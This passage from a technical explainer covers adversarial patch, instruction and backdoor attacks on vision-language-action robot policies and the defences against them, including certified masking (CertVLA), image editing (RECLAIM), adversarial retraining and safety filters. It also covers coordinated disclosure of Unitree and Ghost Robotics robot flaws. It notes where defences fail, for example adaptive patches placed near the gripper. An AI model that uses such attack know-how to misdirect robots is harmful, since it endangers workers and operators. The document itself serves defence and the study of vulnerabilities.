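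Both *RobustVLA* papers tested only noise and preset changes. Guo and colleagues search for the worst noise during training, but their test disturbances don't respond to the policy. Their "adversarial prompts" contain irrelevant phrases and typing errors, not misspellings optimised to redirect the arm. Even with these prompts, success rose only from 79.2% to 80.2%. The 28 disturbance types in *STRONG-VLA* are also fixed in advance. PerturBot's tests use misleading objects and failed grasps, but no program searches for the worst ones.

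Robustness to small changes in every pixel, such as noise with $\varepsilon = 8$, doesn't imply robustness to a patch that can change a small area completely. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) trains against a patch instead. For each batch, the program improves the patch over several steps and then retrains the vision encoder against it. At regular intervals, it restarts from a random patch, which presumably keeps the encoder from learning to resist just one pattern. A team worried about printed labels should begin with this kind of training, or with masking defences that hide parts of the image, rather than general pixel noise.

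### Choosing and checking a repair

For the warehouse arm, the choice of repair depends on what the controls showed:

| Finding | First repair to try |
|---|---|
| An ordinary label causes as many failures as the optimised one | Add demonstrations with many different labels and positions |
| Failures occur under new light or at another table height | Collect data in those conditions |
| The arm reaches for the wrong object or continues after an empty grasp | Add examples in which the usual shortcut gives the wrong action |
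| Only an optimised label causes failures | Retrain against labels of the size and placement allowed by the threat model |
| Only altered instructions cause failures | Accept validated commands or task numbers, and retrain only if free wording is essential |

Retraining against an attack makes sense if the attacker in the threat model could really produce it and the likely damage justifies some loss of ordinary performance. The work could then proceed as follows:

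1. Save the old policy and set the largest acceptable drop in normal success, such as 2 percentage points.
2. Check that the recorded action is still correct for the altered images. A label that hides the part of the box that the gripper needs should not keep the old action.
3. Begin with small, weak labels and increase their size or the number of search steps. Stop when resistance no longer improves or normal success falls too far.
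4. Train another copy for the same time with random labels. If it does equally well, the inner search isn't worth its computing time.

The team then needs to test the new policy as thoroughly as the old one:

- **Normal work:** Run both versions with ordinary boxes, in enough rollouts to detect the largest acceptable drop.
- **Conditions absent from training:** Include other lighting, boxes and camera positions. The simulated car's worst results appeared in an unfamiliar season.
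- **A new attack:** Repeat the label search on the new weights with at least the original effort, new starting patterns and one search method that was not part of the training. Also try the old labels and ones made on the public base model.
- **Necessary reactions:** Move the target, name another item and let the gripper close on nothing, and check that the action changes accordingly.
- **Harm:** Measure contact force and entries to the workers' side separately from task success.
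- **The installed version:** Repeat the worst cases with the quantised model on the computer that will control the arm.

If the new search finds another harmful label, the team can add it to the training and repeat the tests. This may take several rounds, since each retrained network can have different weak points. If the network still fails the pass criterion on the worst label after two or three rounds, changing the cell is probably better, for instance by having a worker cover all printed labels before the box reaches the cameras.

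## Defences that prove a bound on the robot's action

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee about a model's output for every attack within a stated limit, including attacks that nobody has tried. It would therefore end the cycle of repairs and new attack searches. It differs from certification, in which a manufacturer or an outside body formally finds that a product meets a law or standard. A theorem about camera images doesn't show that a gripper's force is acceptable, and a certified product may contain a policy with no proven guarantees.

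Lechner and colleagues' laser network already had such a guarantee, but its input was 541 distances rather than camera images. Most early work on patches in images concerned classifiers, which only have to label the image.

### Proving that a label survives a patch

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) hides the patch under a mask. Because the defender doesn't know where the patch is, the program uses a set of masks placed so that at least one of them completely covers any permitted patch. It classifies the image once under each mask and, if all the labels agree, returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and classifies the image again with a second mask added, trying every mask in the set one at a time. If no second mask changes the differing label, the program returns that label. If no differing label passes this test, it returns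 the majority label.

The proof assumes that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Then at least one label in the first round is correct, the one from the mask that covers the patch. A wrong dissenting label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and the classifier then gives the correct label. The correct label passes because its first mask has already covered the patch.

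With this method, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of test images in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, against any square patch covering up to 2% of the pixels. Accuracy without a patch was 83.9%.

### Why actions are harder than labels

A robot model will rarely produce exactly the same arm movement from two masked images of a box, whereas an image classifier can label two masked images of a dog "dog". A certificate for actions therefore needs a tolerance, and somebody has to choose its size.

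The closed loop causes more trouble. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if a step-by-step guarantee fails at a single step, it no longer gives a useful bound on the whole episode. The attacker can also watch the robot and save the strongest interference for the moment that matters most. Their solution adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation and certifies the final result instead of each action. Suppose that the policy reaches a certain total reward with probability $p$ when nobody attacks. If all the attacker's changes over the episode have a combined Euclidean length of at most $B$, the probability under attack is at least

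$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $p = 0.95$ and $B = \sigma$, the guarantee is 74%.

This works for slight changes to a few numbers or to every pixel, but not for patches. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 colour values. Changing each by half its range produces a change of length $0.5\sqrt{7500} \approx 43$ in a single image. Even with $\sigma = 0.5$, which would add enough noise to obscure the picture, $B/\sigma$ is about 87 and the guarantee is practically zero.

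*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much a robot's action changes when its camera shifts by small random amounts. The method computes a radius that the change in action should exceed only with a chosen small probability. This is useful for a camera that drifts on its mount, but it gives no guarantee against an attacker, who wouldn't choose the shift at random.

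### CertVLA step by step

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) apply the masking idea to VLAs in *CertVLA*. Several of them also worked on the attack in *When Robots Obey the Patch*.

The method must first measure how much masks change the robot's actions when there is no attack. Let $A_i$ be the action chunk that the policy computes with mask $i$ on the image, and $A_{i,j}$ the chunk with masks $i$ and $j$.

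1. **Measure disagreement.** For the $h$ actions that the robot will execute, each consisting of $D$ numbers, the program computes
$$d(A_{i,j}, A_i) = \frac{1}{hD}\sum_{r=1}^{h}\sum_{u=1}^{D}\frac{|A_{i,j,r,u} - A_{i,r,u}|}{\eta_{r,u}}.$$
Here $\eta_{r,u}$ is the distance from $A_{i,r,u}$ to the farther end of its permitted range, so $d$ runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible).
2. **Scale it by normal variation.** A mask over the gripper changes the action more than a mask over bare table. For each pair of masks, the program finds the value $Q_{i,j}$ that $d$ stays below in 95% of clean queries. The scaled disagreement is $z_{i,j} = d(A_{i,j}, A_i)/Q_{i,j}$, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
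3. **Set the threshold.** On a separate set of clean rollouts, the program computes one score per rollout,
$$S = \max_{q}\,\min_{i}\,\max_{j}\, z_{q,i,j},$$
where $q$ runs over the policy's queries. This is the smallest threshold at which every query has at least one first mask that agrees with all the second masks. As in RoboART, conformal prediction sets the threshold: $\tau$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest of the $n$ scores, where $\alpha$ is the share of clean rollouts that the operator is willing to see rejected.

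During operation, the program goes through the first masks in order. It compares $A_i$ with $A_{i,j}$ for every second mask $j$ and moves on as soon as one $z_{i,j}$ exceeds $\tau$. If all of them stay within $\tau$, the robot executes $A_i$ and the query passes. Here is an invented example with three masks, a patch under mask 2 and $\tau = 1.5$:

| First mask | Adding mask 1 | Adding mask 2 | Adding mask 3 | Outcome |
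|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.3 | not run | Rejected |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | Accepted |

Mask 1 alone leaves the patch visible. Adding mask 2 hides the patch and changes the action sharply, which shows that the patch was influencing the action. When mask 2 is applied first, adding the other masks barely changes the action, so the robot executes the action computed under mask 2.

If no first mask passes, the robot still executes the candidate with the lowest score found so far. A single failed query makes the whole rollout lose its certificate.

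### What the theorem guarantees

If every query in a rollout passes and the patch always fits inside the permitted square, then each action chunk the robot executed was within the calibrated tolerance of one that the policy would have computed without the patch, from a view of the same scene under two masks. This is because the program compared the executed action with the action under every second mask, and one of those masks covered the patch. The guarantee holds for any patch pattern, even if the patch moves between queries.

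This guarantees consistency but not task success. To guarantee success, Lu and colleagues need a further condition, dual-mask rollout correctness, which requires that every rollout complete the task if all its actions stay within the tolerance of such patch-free, double-masked actions. For an image classifier, a program can verify the corresponding condition by trying all pairs of masks on a labelled picture. For a robot, the condition would have to hold for every sequence of slightly different actions and every state they lead to. No finite number of runs can check this, so in practice task success is measured rather than proved.

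A certified policy also keeps any faults it has without an attack. If the arm would push a worker's hand aside with no patch in view, it can do the same in a fully certified rollout.

### Patch size, mask size and stride

Suppose that the patch is at most $P$ pixels wide, each mask is $M$ pixels wide and neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart. The masks cover every possible patch position if

$$P \le M - s + 1.$$

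In an image 224 pixels wide, with $P = 38$, $s = 24$ and $M = 61$, the first mask covers pixels 0 to 60 and the next covers pixels 24 to 84. A 38-pixel patch that starts at pixel 23 ends at pixel 60, so the first mask just covers it. The next mask covers a 38-pixel patch that starts at pixel 24. Neither mask would fully cover a 39-pixel patch that starts at pixel 23.

An operator can use fewer masks, but each must then be larger. These figures follow from the formulas of Xiang and colleagues for $P = 38$:

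| Masks per side | Masks in total ($K$) | Stride | Mask width | Image hidden by one mask | Most masked evaluations per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 47 | 84 | 14% | 272 |
| 8 | 64 | 24 | 61 | 7% | 4,160 |
| 12 | 144 | 16 | 53 | 6% | 20,880 |

In Lu and colleagues' tests, using more and smaller masks improved both task success and the share of certified successes, because each mask hid less of the scene from the policy. Certifying against larger patches lowered both.

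The limit $P$ is in pixels, so whether a label is within it depends on how wide the camera's view is. The warehouse arm's overhead camera covers a square metre, so a label 10 centimetres wide takes up about 22 pixels, well under the limit. But when the wrist camera gets close enough that its view is less than about 59 centimetres wide, the same label exceeds 38 pixels and the guarantee no longer holds. This may well happen just before the grasp, when a wrong movement does the most damage. Using two cameras is also a problem if the patch can appear anywhere in either view, because the masks must then cover every combination of positions, and 64 positions per camera make 4,096 combinations.

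### The cost of a full check

With $K = 64$, a full check takes 64 evaluations with one mask and $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ with two, or $K(K+1) = 4{,}160$ in total, plus one for the unmasked image. If the first mask passes, about 65 evaluations are enough. The worst case is rare because a rejected first mask usually fails before its last comparison.

OpenVLA takes about 265 milliseconds per call on a high-end consumer graphics card. Running 65 calls one after another would take 17 seconds, and running 4,160 would take 18 minutes. π0 takes 73 milliseconds per call, which would reduce those times to just under 5 seconds and about 5 minutes. A robot that executes 0.4 seconds of motion between queries can't wait that long. Running many masked images in parallel would help, but a site would need a lot more hardware to keep the arm at its normal speed.

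The full check may be more practical away from the robot. If the results for every first mask agree with those for every second mask on a clean recorded image, no patch within the size limit can prevent that query from passing, because the mask that covers the patch gives exactly the same results as it does on the clean image. The order of two masks doesn't matter if they fill in the same colour, so the check takes 2,080 distinct evaluations, or about two and a half minutes per image with π0. A team could check some 200 recorded images overnight and find the moments when the policy is most exposed.

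### Results in simulation and on a real arm

These are the average percentages of LIBERO rollouts under attack that completed the task, and that completed it with every query certified:

| Policy | Patch: completed | Patch: completed and certified | Altered object texture: completed | Altered object texture: completed and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained on masked images | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.25 | 56.25 |
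| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.75 |
| π0 | 83.5 | 61.75 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.75 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

The figures for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are impressive, given how badly patches hurt both models' performance in earlier tests. The benefit for π0 is less clear because, in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, π0 still completed 83.5% to 86% of its tasks under transferred patches with no defence.

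All the main results use $\alpha = 0.5$, which allows the check to reject up to half of all clean rollouts. An operator who stopped the arm whenever a query failed could therefore interrupt up to half of its normal work when there is no attack. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces these false alarms but raises $\tau$, so the robot's actions can deviate further and still count as consistent. With 19 calibration rollouts, for example, $\alpha = 0.5$ sets $\tau$ to the tenth smallest score, and $\alpha = 0.05$ sets it to the largest.

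The high certified rates are also a little puzzling. A threshold near the median of the clean scores should pass about half of similar rollouts, but 94% of OpenVLA-OFT's attacked rollouts both passed and succeeded. This might be due to a small calibration set or to test rollouts that were easier than the calibration ones. A repeat of the experiment should report the pass rate for new clean rollouts alongside the rate under attack.

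On a real arm, π0.5 completed 90% of trials without a patch and 40% with one. With the defence, it completed 60% of patched trials, and 30% were both successful and certified. Ten trials per condition are far too few to tell 40% from 60% reliably, but they do show that certificates are much harder to obtain on hardware than in LIBERO, where the same policy averaged 76.5%.

### Defences without a proof

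The defence in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* retrains only the vision encoder. That work also introduced the attack it defends against, the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), which distorts the encoder's output. If $E_0$ is the original encoder, $v$ a clean image and $v\oplus\delta$ the same image with a patch, the new encoder $E$ minimises

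$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|E(v) - E_0(v)\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|E(v\oplus\delta) - E_0(v)\|^2.$$

It should thus produce the original features whether or not a patch is present. The rest of the policy stays as it was, and the robot needs no extra computing time. OpenVLA's failure rates in per cent changed as follows:

| LIBERO suite | No patch | EDPA patch | Strongest 2024 patch method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1 → 17.9 | 100 → 39.4 | 98.9 → 65.4 |
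| Object | 12.0 → 17.3 | 100 → 58.6 | 92.5 → 58.8 |
| Goal | 26.9 → 22.8 | 100 → 73.9 | 98.6 → 91.6 |
| Long | 48.1 → 49.0 | 100 → 91.2 | 99.6 → 97.4 |

The policy performs only slightly worse in normal work, but it still fails about two thirds of the time under the patch it trained against. The benefit of that training almost disappears on long tasks, where a robot has more opportunities to go wrong.

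*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy unchanged and edits its camera image. It looks for regions that hold the model's attention for a long time, discounting the arm and gripper because these attract attention anyway. It tries nine edits on each suspicious region, such as grey filling, blurring and reconstruction from the surroundings. It favours edits that draw attention away from the region and make the model more certain of its next action. The robot keeps the chosen edit for up to 20 control steps before another full search.

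RECLAIM raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0% to 52.9% under the strongest 2024 attack, compared with 68.75% without a patch. With RECLAIM, the success rate was 54% to 55% under EDPA and the transferable patch from *When Robots Obey the Patch*, and 38% under a fourth attack. RECLAIM raised the success rate of another VLA, NORA, only from 37% to 40%.

The edits can also remove things the robot needs. On the Long suite without a patch, success fell from 50% to 30%. That is a drop from only 10 successes to 6, but success also fell from 53% to 28% over 60 rollouts with a harmless grey square. Zhu and colleagues tested only patches made in advance. An adaptive attacker could design a patch that attracts attention next to the gripper, where the program is least likely to treat it as an attack.

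RECLAIM takes an average of 549 milliseconds per step. Most steps take 263 milliseconds, but a full search takes 5.9 seconds, and a robot that keeps moving under attack during that time may not recover. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery by letting a patch disturb OpenVLA-OFT, removing it, and checking whether the policy could still finish in the remaining steps. On the Long suite, the policy recovered in 70.7% of episodes when the patch was removed one action chunk after it took effect, but in only 36.2% when it was removed after five chunks, or two seconds. With a random patch, it recovered in 95.7%. Errors of the same size as the attack's but in one fixed, random direction left 87.0% of episodes recoverable, so the optimised patch leads the robot into positions that are particularly hard to recover from. All the failures were time-outs, and some might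 have recovered with more time.

The same experiment included retrained policies that took over while the patch was still in view. One succeeded in 47.4% of episodes when it took over after one chunk and in 20.5% when it took over after five. The delay affected success much more than the choice among three training methods.

### Safety filters that do not trust the policy

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes a command only when the command would lead somewhere forbidden. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the usual form, a control barrier function. Let $h$ be the distance to a forbidden zone. The filter picks the command closest to the policy's own for which

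$$\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the distance changes and $\alpha$ is now a gain chosen by the engineer. The arm may therefore approach at a speed of at most $\alpha h$. With $\alpha = 10$ per second, that is half a metre per second at a distance of 5 centimetres and 10 centimetres per second at 1 centimetre. The rule also shows how much delay it can stand. An arm moving at $\alpha h$ covers the whole distance $h$ in $1/\alpha$ seconds, so with this gain a measurement that is 100 milliseconds old could use up the entire margin.

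*VLSA* (2025) introduced a filter of this kind for VLAs, called AEGIS, and describes its safety guarantees as mathematically proven. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended the filter from the gripper to the wrist and forearm. A vision-language model names the hazard, a depth camera measures it, and the program tracks its movement in the image. In simulations with π0.5 and moving hazards, the extended filter reduced the share of episodes in which the hazard was disturbed by more than a millimetre from 65.6% to 27.3%, while an adapted AEGIS reduced it to 35.7%. Task success hardly changed. On a real arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The filter's calculation takes about 2 milliseconds.

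Collisions still occur because the proof assumes that the hazard is stationary, measurements are exact, the robot starts in a safe position and a safe command always exists. None of these conditions holds reliably on a working robot. Agarwal acknowledges this and treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result. In 6 of 624 episodes, the filter guarded the wrong object. When the filter finds no safe command, it lets the policy's own command through, and a site should replace that behaviour with a controlled stop.

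Attackers can also target the filter itself. In Agarwal's hardware trials, the policy and the filter relied on the same external camera, so an adversarial patch might mislead both. For this reason, *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) tests filters with noisy or outdated distances. *Not an Accident* (2026) reports flaws in existing filter algorithms that attackers can exploit to cause collisions.

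Fixed limits on the arm's speed and position avoid much of this. The controller can enforce them using only the joint sensors, and they apply regardless of the policy's inputs or training.

### What each defence leaves open

| Defence | Large patches | Altered instructions | Backdoors | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertVLA | No guarantee above the size limit | No protection | Covers only visible triggers within the size limit | 65 to 4,160 masked evaluations per query |
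| RECLAIM | Tested at 5% of the image | No protection | Untested; may remove a visible trigger | 5.9 seconds for a full search |
| EDPA defence | Tested at 5% of the image | No protection | Untested | None added |
| Filter with a camera | May mislead the filter too | Limits collisions, not wrong tasks | Limits collisions, not wrong tasks | About 2 milliseconds, but needs fresh distances |
| Fixed speed and position limits | No effect on the limits | Wrong tasks within the limits | Wrong tasks within the limits | Stopping distance of the arm |

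CertVLA can't detect an altered instruction or a backdoor phrase, because the policy receives the same words under every mask. The masked actions then all lead to the same wrong destination, so the query passes. The theorem can still apply to a sticker that triggers a backdoor, since it makes no assumption about why a pattern misleads the policy, but an open drawer as the trigger would usually be too large to mask.

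For the warehouse arm, the position limit should come first. The attacker wants the arm to move towards the workers' side, and a controller that stops the arm at the limit prevents this for any label, even one nobody has thought of. The limit doesn't protect a worker who reaches into the box on the permitted side, so the cell still needs its floor scanner and a cap on contact force. With the limit in place, retraining and masking mainly reduce the number of dropped boxes, and the site can decide on that basis whether they are worthwhile.

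## Coordinated disclosure of flaws in robots and their models

A warehouse that discovers a harmful label can put a position limit in its own controller, but other sites with the same model stay exposed until somebody tells them. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it, and the two sides publish it on an agreed schedule. The software industry's established procedure for this works reasonably well for flaws in a robot's Bluetooth connection or cloud service, but much less well for flaws in a learned policy.

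### From private report to publication

Two international standards describe the procedure. ISO/IEC 29147 deals with a company's contact with the outside world, meaning how it receives reports and publishes warnings. ISO/IEC 30111 deals with the work inside the company. Together they lead to roughly this sequence:

1. The finder sends a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The company reproduces it, works out which versions have it and checks related products.
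3. An authorised body reserves a CVE number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.
4. The company develops a fix, tests it and distributes it.
5. Both sides publish the affected versions, the severity and what users should do.

Publishing a flaw early helps attackers while users have no fix, but a company with no deadline may never fix it. As a compromise, finders usually keep the flaw private until a publication date they have announced.

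Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may issue CVE numbers. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, CNAs include manufacturers, open-source projects, national response teams and research groups. The CNA whose declared scope best fits the flaw, often the manufacturer, gets the first chance to issue a number. If that CNA offers no usable way to request one, the finder can go to another. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) lists a group called Austin Hackers Anonymous as the source of the record for one flaw in a Unitree product. The rules don't prescribe a disclosure policy, and a CNA can issue a number for a flaw that hasn't been fixed.

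VicOne, the company behind the robot contest at DEF CON, has extended coordinated disclosure to robots. VicOne LAB R7's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* follows ISO/IEC 29147 and covers perception, decision-making and actuation logic as well as firmware and middleware. It also covers simulators and digital twins where tampering could affect real-world safety decisions. Including them is sensible because someone who alters a simulator could make a dangerous robot control policy pass its tests. The disclosure policy excludes general office software, generic chips and products past their end of life.

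The policy calls for a proof of concept but doesn't specify whether a patch that causes failures in 30% of rollouts would qualify. It also doesn't specify how many days should pass between report and publication. VicOne LAB R7 must follow the CVE Program's rules when it issues CVE numbers, so a perception failure isn't eligible for one just because perception is in the lab's scope.

### The Unitree G1

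Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids, has had to build a disclosure process quickly. In September 2025, researchers made public a Bluetooth flaw in four of its robot models. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes the flaw. The next month, security researcher Olivier Laflamme and a colleague found a way to take over Unitree's Go2 robot dog.

*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) gives a dated account of reporting two flaws to Unitree. Laflamme wrote to the company on 29 October 2025 to ask where to send a report, and got an answer the next day. A week later, a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory shared the confidential report on X, apparently in good faith. Unitree opened an official disclosure programme on 19 November. Laflamme first tried to reserve CVE numbers on 5 January and got them on 20 February, within hours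 of asking VulnCheck, a security company that issues them. Unitree released a patch on 24 February, and he published three days later, about four months after first contact. He expects one of the flaws to remain in the educational edition because of that edition's purpose. Its buyers presumably need to run their own programs on the robot, which makes it hard to distinguish a feature from a flaw.

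He next examined the G1 EDU, the educational edition of a humanoid that weighs about 40 kilograms, and found two ways to gain full control of the computer that moves it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) records the first, in which an attacker on the same network could exploit a file-upload function in the robot's chatbot. The second, recorded in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), required only Bluetooth range. It relied partly on Unitree's cloud service, which gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in user without checking who owned the robot.

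The dates up to 27 August come mainly from Laflamme's own timeline, as quoted by Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, and from the CVE records:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Laflamme discovers the cloud flaw |
| 1 July to 6 August | Unitree makes its cloud service check ownership before releasing a key |
| 6 August | Unitree pays $5,000: $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the chatbot attack |
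| 27 August | Laflamme publishes, and both CVE records appear, covering firmware up to 1.5.2 |
| 1 September | Unitree releases firmware 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the attack |

Paganini says the cloud fix came about two months after the report, so the report probably dates from May or early June. The last row is based on Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), which cites Laflamme for the release date and adds that he hasn't checked the fix himself. The same article lists his total bounties as $6,700. Neither source explains the extra $1,700, which might be from a later payment.

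The cloud fix was quick because Unitree could make it on its own servers, without owners installing anything, but it didn't remove the flaws in the robot. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the Bluetooth route still worked for someone who already had the key or an account linked to that robot. The Hacker News couldn't confirm any fixed firmware version the day after publication. If the firmware release date is right, owners had a public description of two attacks for five days before they could install a repair. Waiting another week would have been better for them, although Laflamme may not have known that the release was so close.

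This is a fairly good result. Paganini reports that Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal. The weakest part was telling owners about the fix. HOL, a security site that copies CVE data, checked the record for the Bluetooth flaw on 11 October and still found no fixed version listed. Six weeks after the reported release, an operator who relied on that record would have concluded that there was no fix to install.

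Laflamme tested whether one hijacked G1 could attack another, but only with two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far such an attack would spread through a fleet. He also points out that an intruder could replace the robot's AI models or switch off collision detection. Adversarial training doesn't help against someone who can replace the weights, so teams that test policies have good reason to read ordinary software security warnings too.

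### A robot dog with no listed fix

Coordinated disclosure can end without a repair, as it did for the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces and security teams use. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, coordinated the disclosure and issued the flaws' identification numbers. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (27 July 2026) describes three flaws in the controller app. One let anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it, watch its cameras and operate its emergency stop without logging in. Another let an intruder join a session unnoticed, and the third could prevent the legitimate operator from regaining control. The advisory lists no reported solution.

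INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) had described three other flaws the previous October, including a way to impersonate the control tablet, and also listed no solution. Ghost Robotics may have fixed some of these flaws for its customers without telling INCIBE, but a customer who reads only the advisories can't know that and has to assume the robot is still vulnerable.

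INCIBE reserved the number for the first of the 2026 flaws on 23 June and published the machine-readable record on 27 July. Its text repeats that there is no solution, but its link to the advisory is tagged "patch". A program that counts repairs by this tag would mark an unrepaired robot as repaired.

Both companies' customers learned about the flaws, but a fix was reported only for Unitree's robots. The Vision 60 advisory was still useful because it gave operators a particular reason to restrict access to the robot's Wi-Fi or keep people away from the robot.

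### Why a flaw in a policy is harder to report

A missing password check fails every time, so the company can confirm the report in minutes. A policy may fail in only some rollouts. Suppose that a printed label makes an arm swing towards the workers' side in 5% of rollouts. If the developer tries the label ten times, the chance of seeing nothing is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60,$$

so a genuine report would more often than not come back marked "cannot reproduce". The developer needs 59 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The same uncertainty returns after the repair. A retrained policy that still fails in 2.5% of rollouts will get through 59 of them without a failure about 22% of the time, and the developer may announce a fix that only halved the problem.

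A useful report needs the same entries as a red team's failure report, including the controls and the exact weights. It also needs to describe the camera set-up, because the developer's robot may have its camera ten centimetres higher, and even an honest attempt to reproduce the failure could then give a different result.

Deciding whom to tell is also difficult. Adversarial patches can transfer between related models, so every robot whose developers started from the same public weights may have the same weakness. Anyone can download such weights, and there may be no list of the companies that did. A private warning would miss most of them, and a warning sent widely enough to reach them all would be nearly public.

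Another problem is the lack of a complete fix. The usual disclosure schedule assumes that keeping a flaw secret allows time for a repair that everyone can then install. But a version of OpenVLA retrained against an adversarial patch still often failed under it, so the wait for a full repair could be indefinite. A more realistic schedule would end when operators have a way to limit the harm, such as a speed cap or a position limit in the controller. The finder could then describe the weakness and the protective measure but withhold the working pattern. If the attack program is already public, withholding the pattern only delays attackers, who could use the program to compute a new one.

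Researchers have sometimes warned manufacturers about attacks on a robot's AI. The University of Pennsylvania reported that it had informed the companies concerned before its researchers published their 2024 work on jailbreaking robots controlled by language models. Those robots were commercial products, so there were companies to notify. There seems to be no settled convention for papers that attack public research models such as OpenVLA, whose developers may no longer be working on them. At a minimum, such a paper could state whom its authors told and when, and which related models they tested.

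### What the CVE rules cover

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Nothing in this excludes AI. In We Speak CVE's *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, three members of the CVE Board discuss the principle that the rules are neutral about technology. The more specific rules, however, make it hard for most policy attacks to qualify. They would probably apply to typical findings as follows:

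| Finding | Relevant rule | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| The update channel accepts files from anyone | A gain in access for an attacker is a security impact | CVE number |
| Someone has planted a backdoor in the weights | Products modified to become malicious may count | Possible |
| A printed label misdirects the arm | Physical attacks count only if the product has or claims a defence against them | Usually none |
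| A misspelled instruction gets past a filter | Bypassing an inherently imperfect defence normally doesn't count | Usually none |
| The arm fails when the table is higher | Without a security impact, there is no vulnerability | None |

A printed label may not count as a "physical attack" under the rules, whose examples are about theft, damage and access to hardware. If it does, the result is odd for a robot with an anti-patch defence. One rule would bring the attack into scope because the robot has the defence, and another would exclude it because every such defence is imperfect. A manufacturer that claimed complete resistance to labels up to a certain size would have less room to argue for exclusion, since a successful attack with such a label would show that the claim was false.

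Most of these rules use "should" or "may", so a CNA has considerable discretion. If a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should normally agree. A robot maker could therefore probably get a CVE number for a flaw in its policy. But no published CVE record seems to cover an adversarial patch, an altered instruction or another attack on a robot policy itself. The existing records for robots seem to describe ordinary software flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a new database from the Robotic Hacking Community that includes 255 robot-specific flaws, 167 of which an attacker could exploit over a network without logging in or needing any action from the user.

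NVIDIA argues that assigning CVE numbers to individual models would mostly be a mistake because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications that load them. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record a similar view from its AI working group, that most issues arise in applications, along with a draft guide to when an AI flaw should get a number. This argument is convincing for a server that runs code hidden in a model file, but less so for a backdoor like the one in *BadVLA*, which is in the weights and gets copied with them. Giving a separate number to each robot that uses those weights wouldn't warn the next company that downloads them.

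Catalogues of AI flaws exist, but they are small. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID). AVID's categories include adversarial examples, data poisoning and physical safety, so a policy attack would fit. But they found that all the vulnerability entries date from 2022 and 2023 and that only two reports are from 2025, so an operator is unlikely to learn about a new weakness there in time.

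### Flaw reports for models

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose a disclosure system for general-purpose AI that doesn't depend on whether a problem counts as a security vulnerability. It has three parts:

- **A standard flaw report.** The finder states the system and version, describes the behaviour and how to reproduce it, and estimates its severity and how often it occurs. Rules of engagement set out what a responsible tester may do.
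- **Broad disclosure programmes.** Developers accept reports about more than security and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules (a "safe harbour").
- **Shared coordination.** A central body passes a report to all the developers and other parties it may concern, since one flaw can affect many models.

This matches the difficulties with robot policies rather well. The report has a place for a failure rate, and the central body could warn other developers who use the same weights. A failure at an unusual table height would be eligible for reporting even without an attack.

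The term "flaw" is so broad that developers could receive thousands of reports about dropped cups, making a report about a crushed hand hard to find. Requiring reporters to provide a failure rate and a control would remove many weak reports, but it would also exclude a bystander who saw a serious failure once. The programme should accept that person's report as an incident and leave the measurements to the developer.

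Companies may also fear that a safe harbour will protect people who cause damage and call it research. For robots, this fear is partly justified, because a model's developer can't authorise tests on somebody else's machine or near somebody else's staff. The rules of engagement would have to limit tests to simulators, robots the tester owns and robot cells with no people in them.

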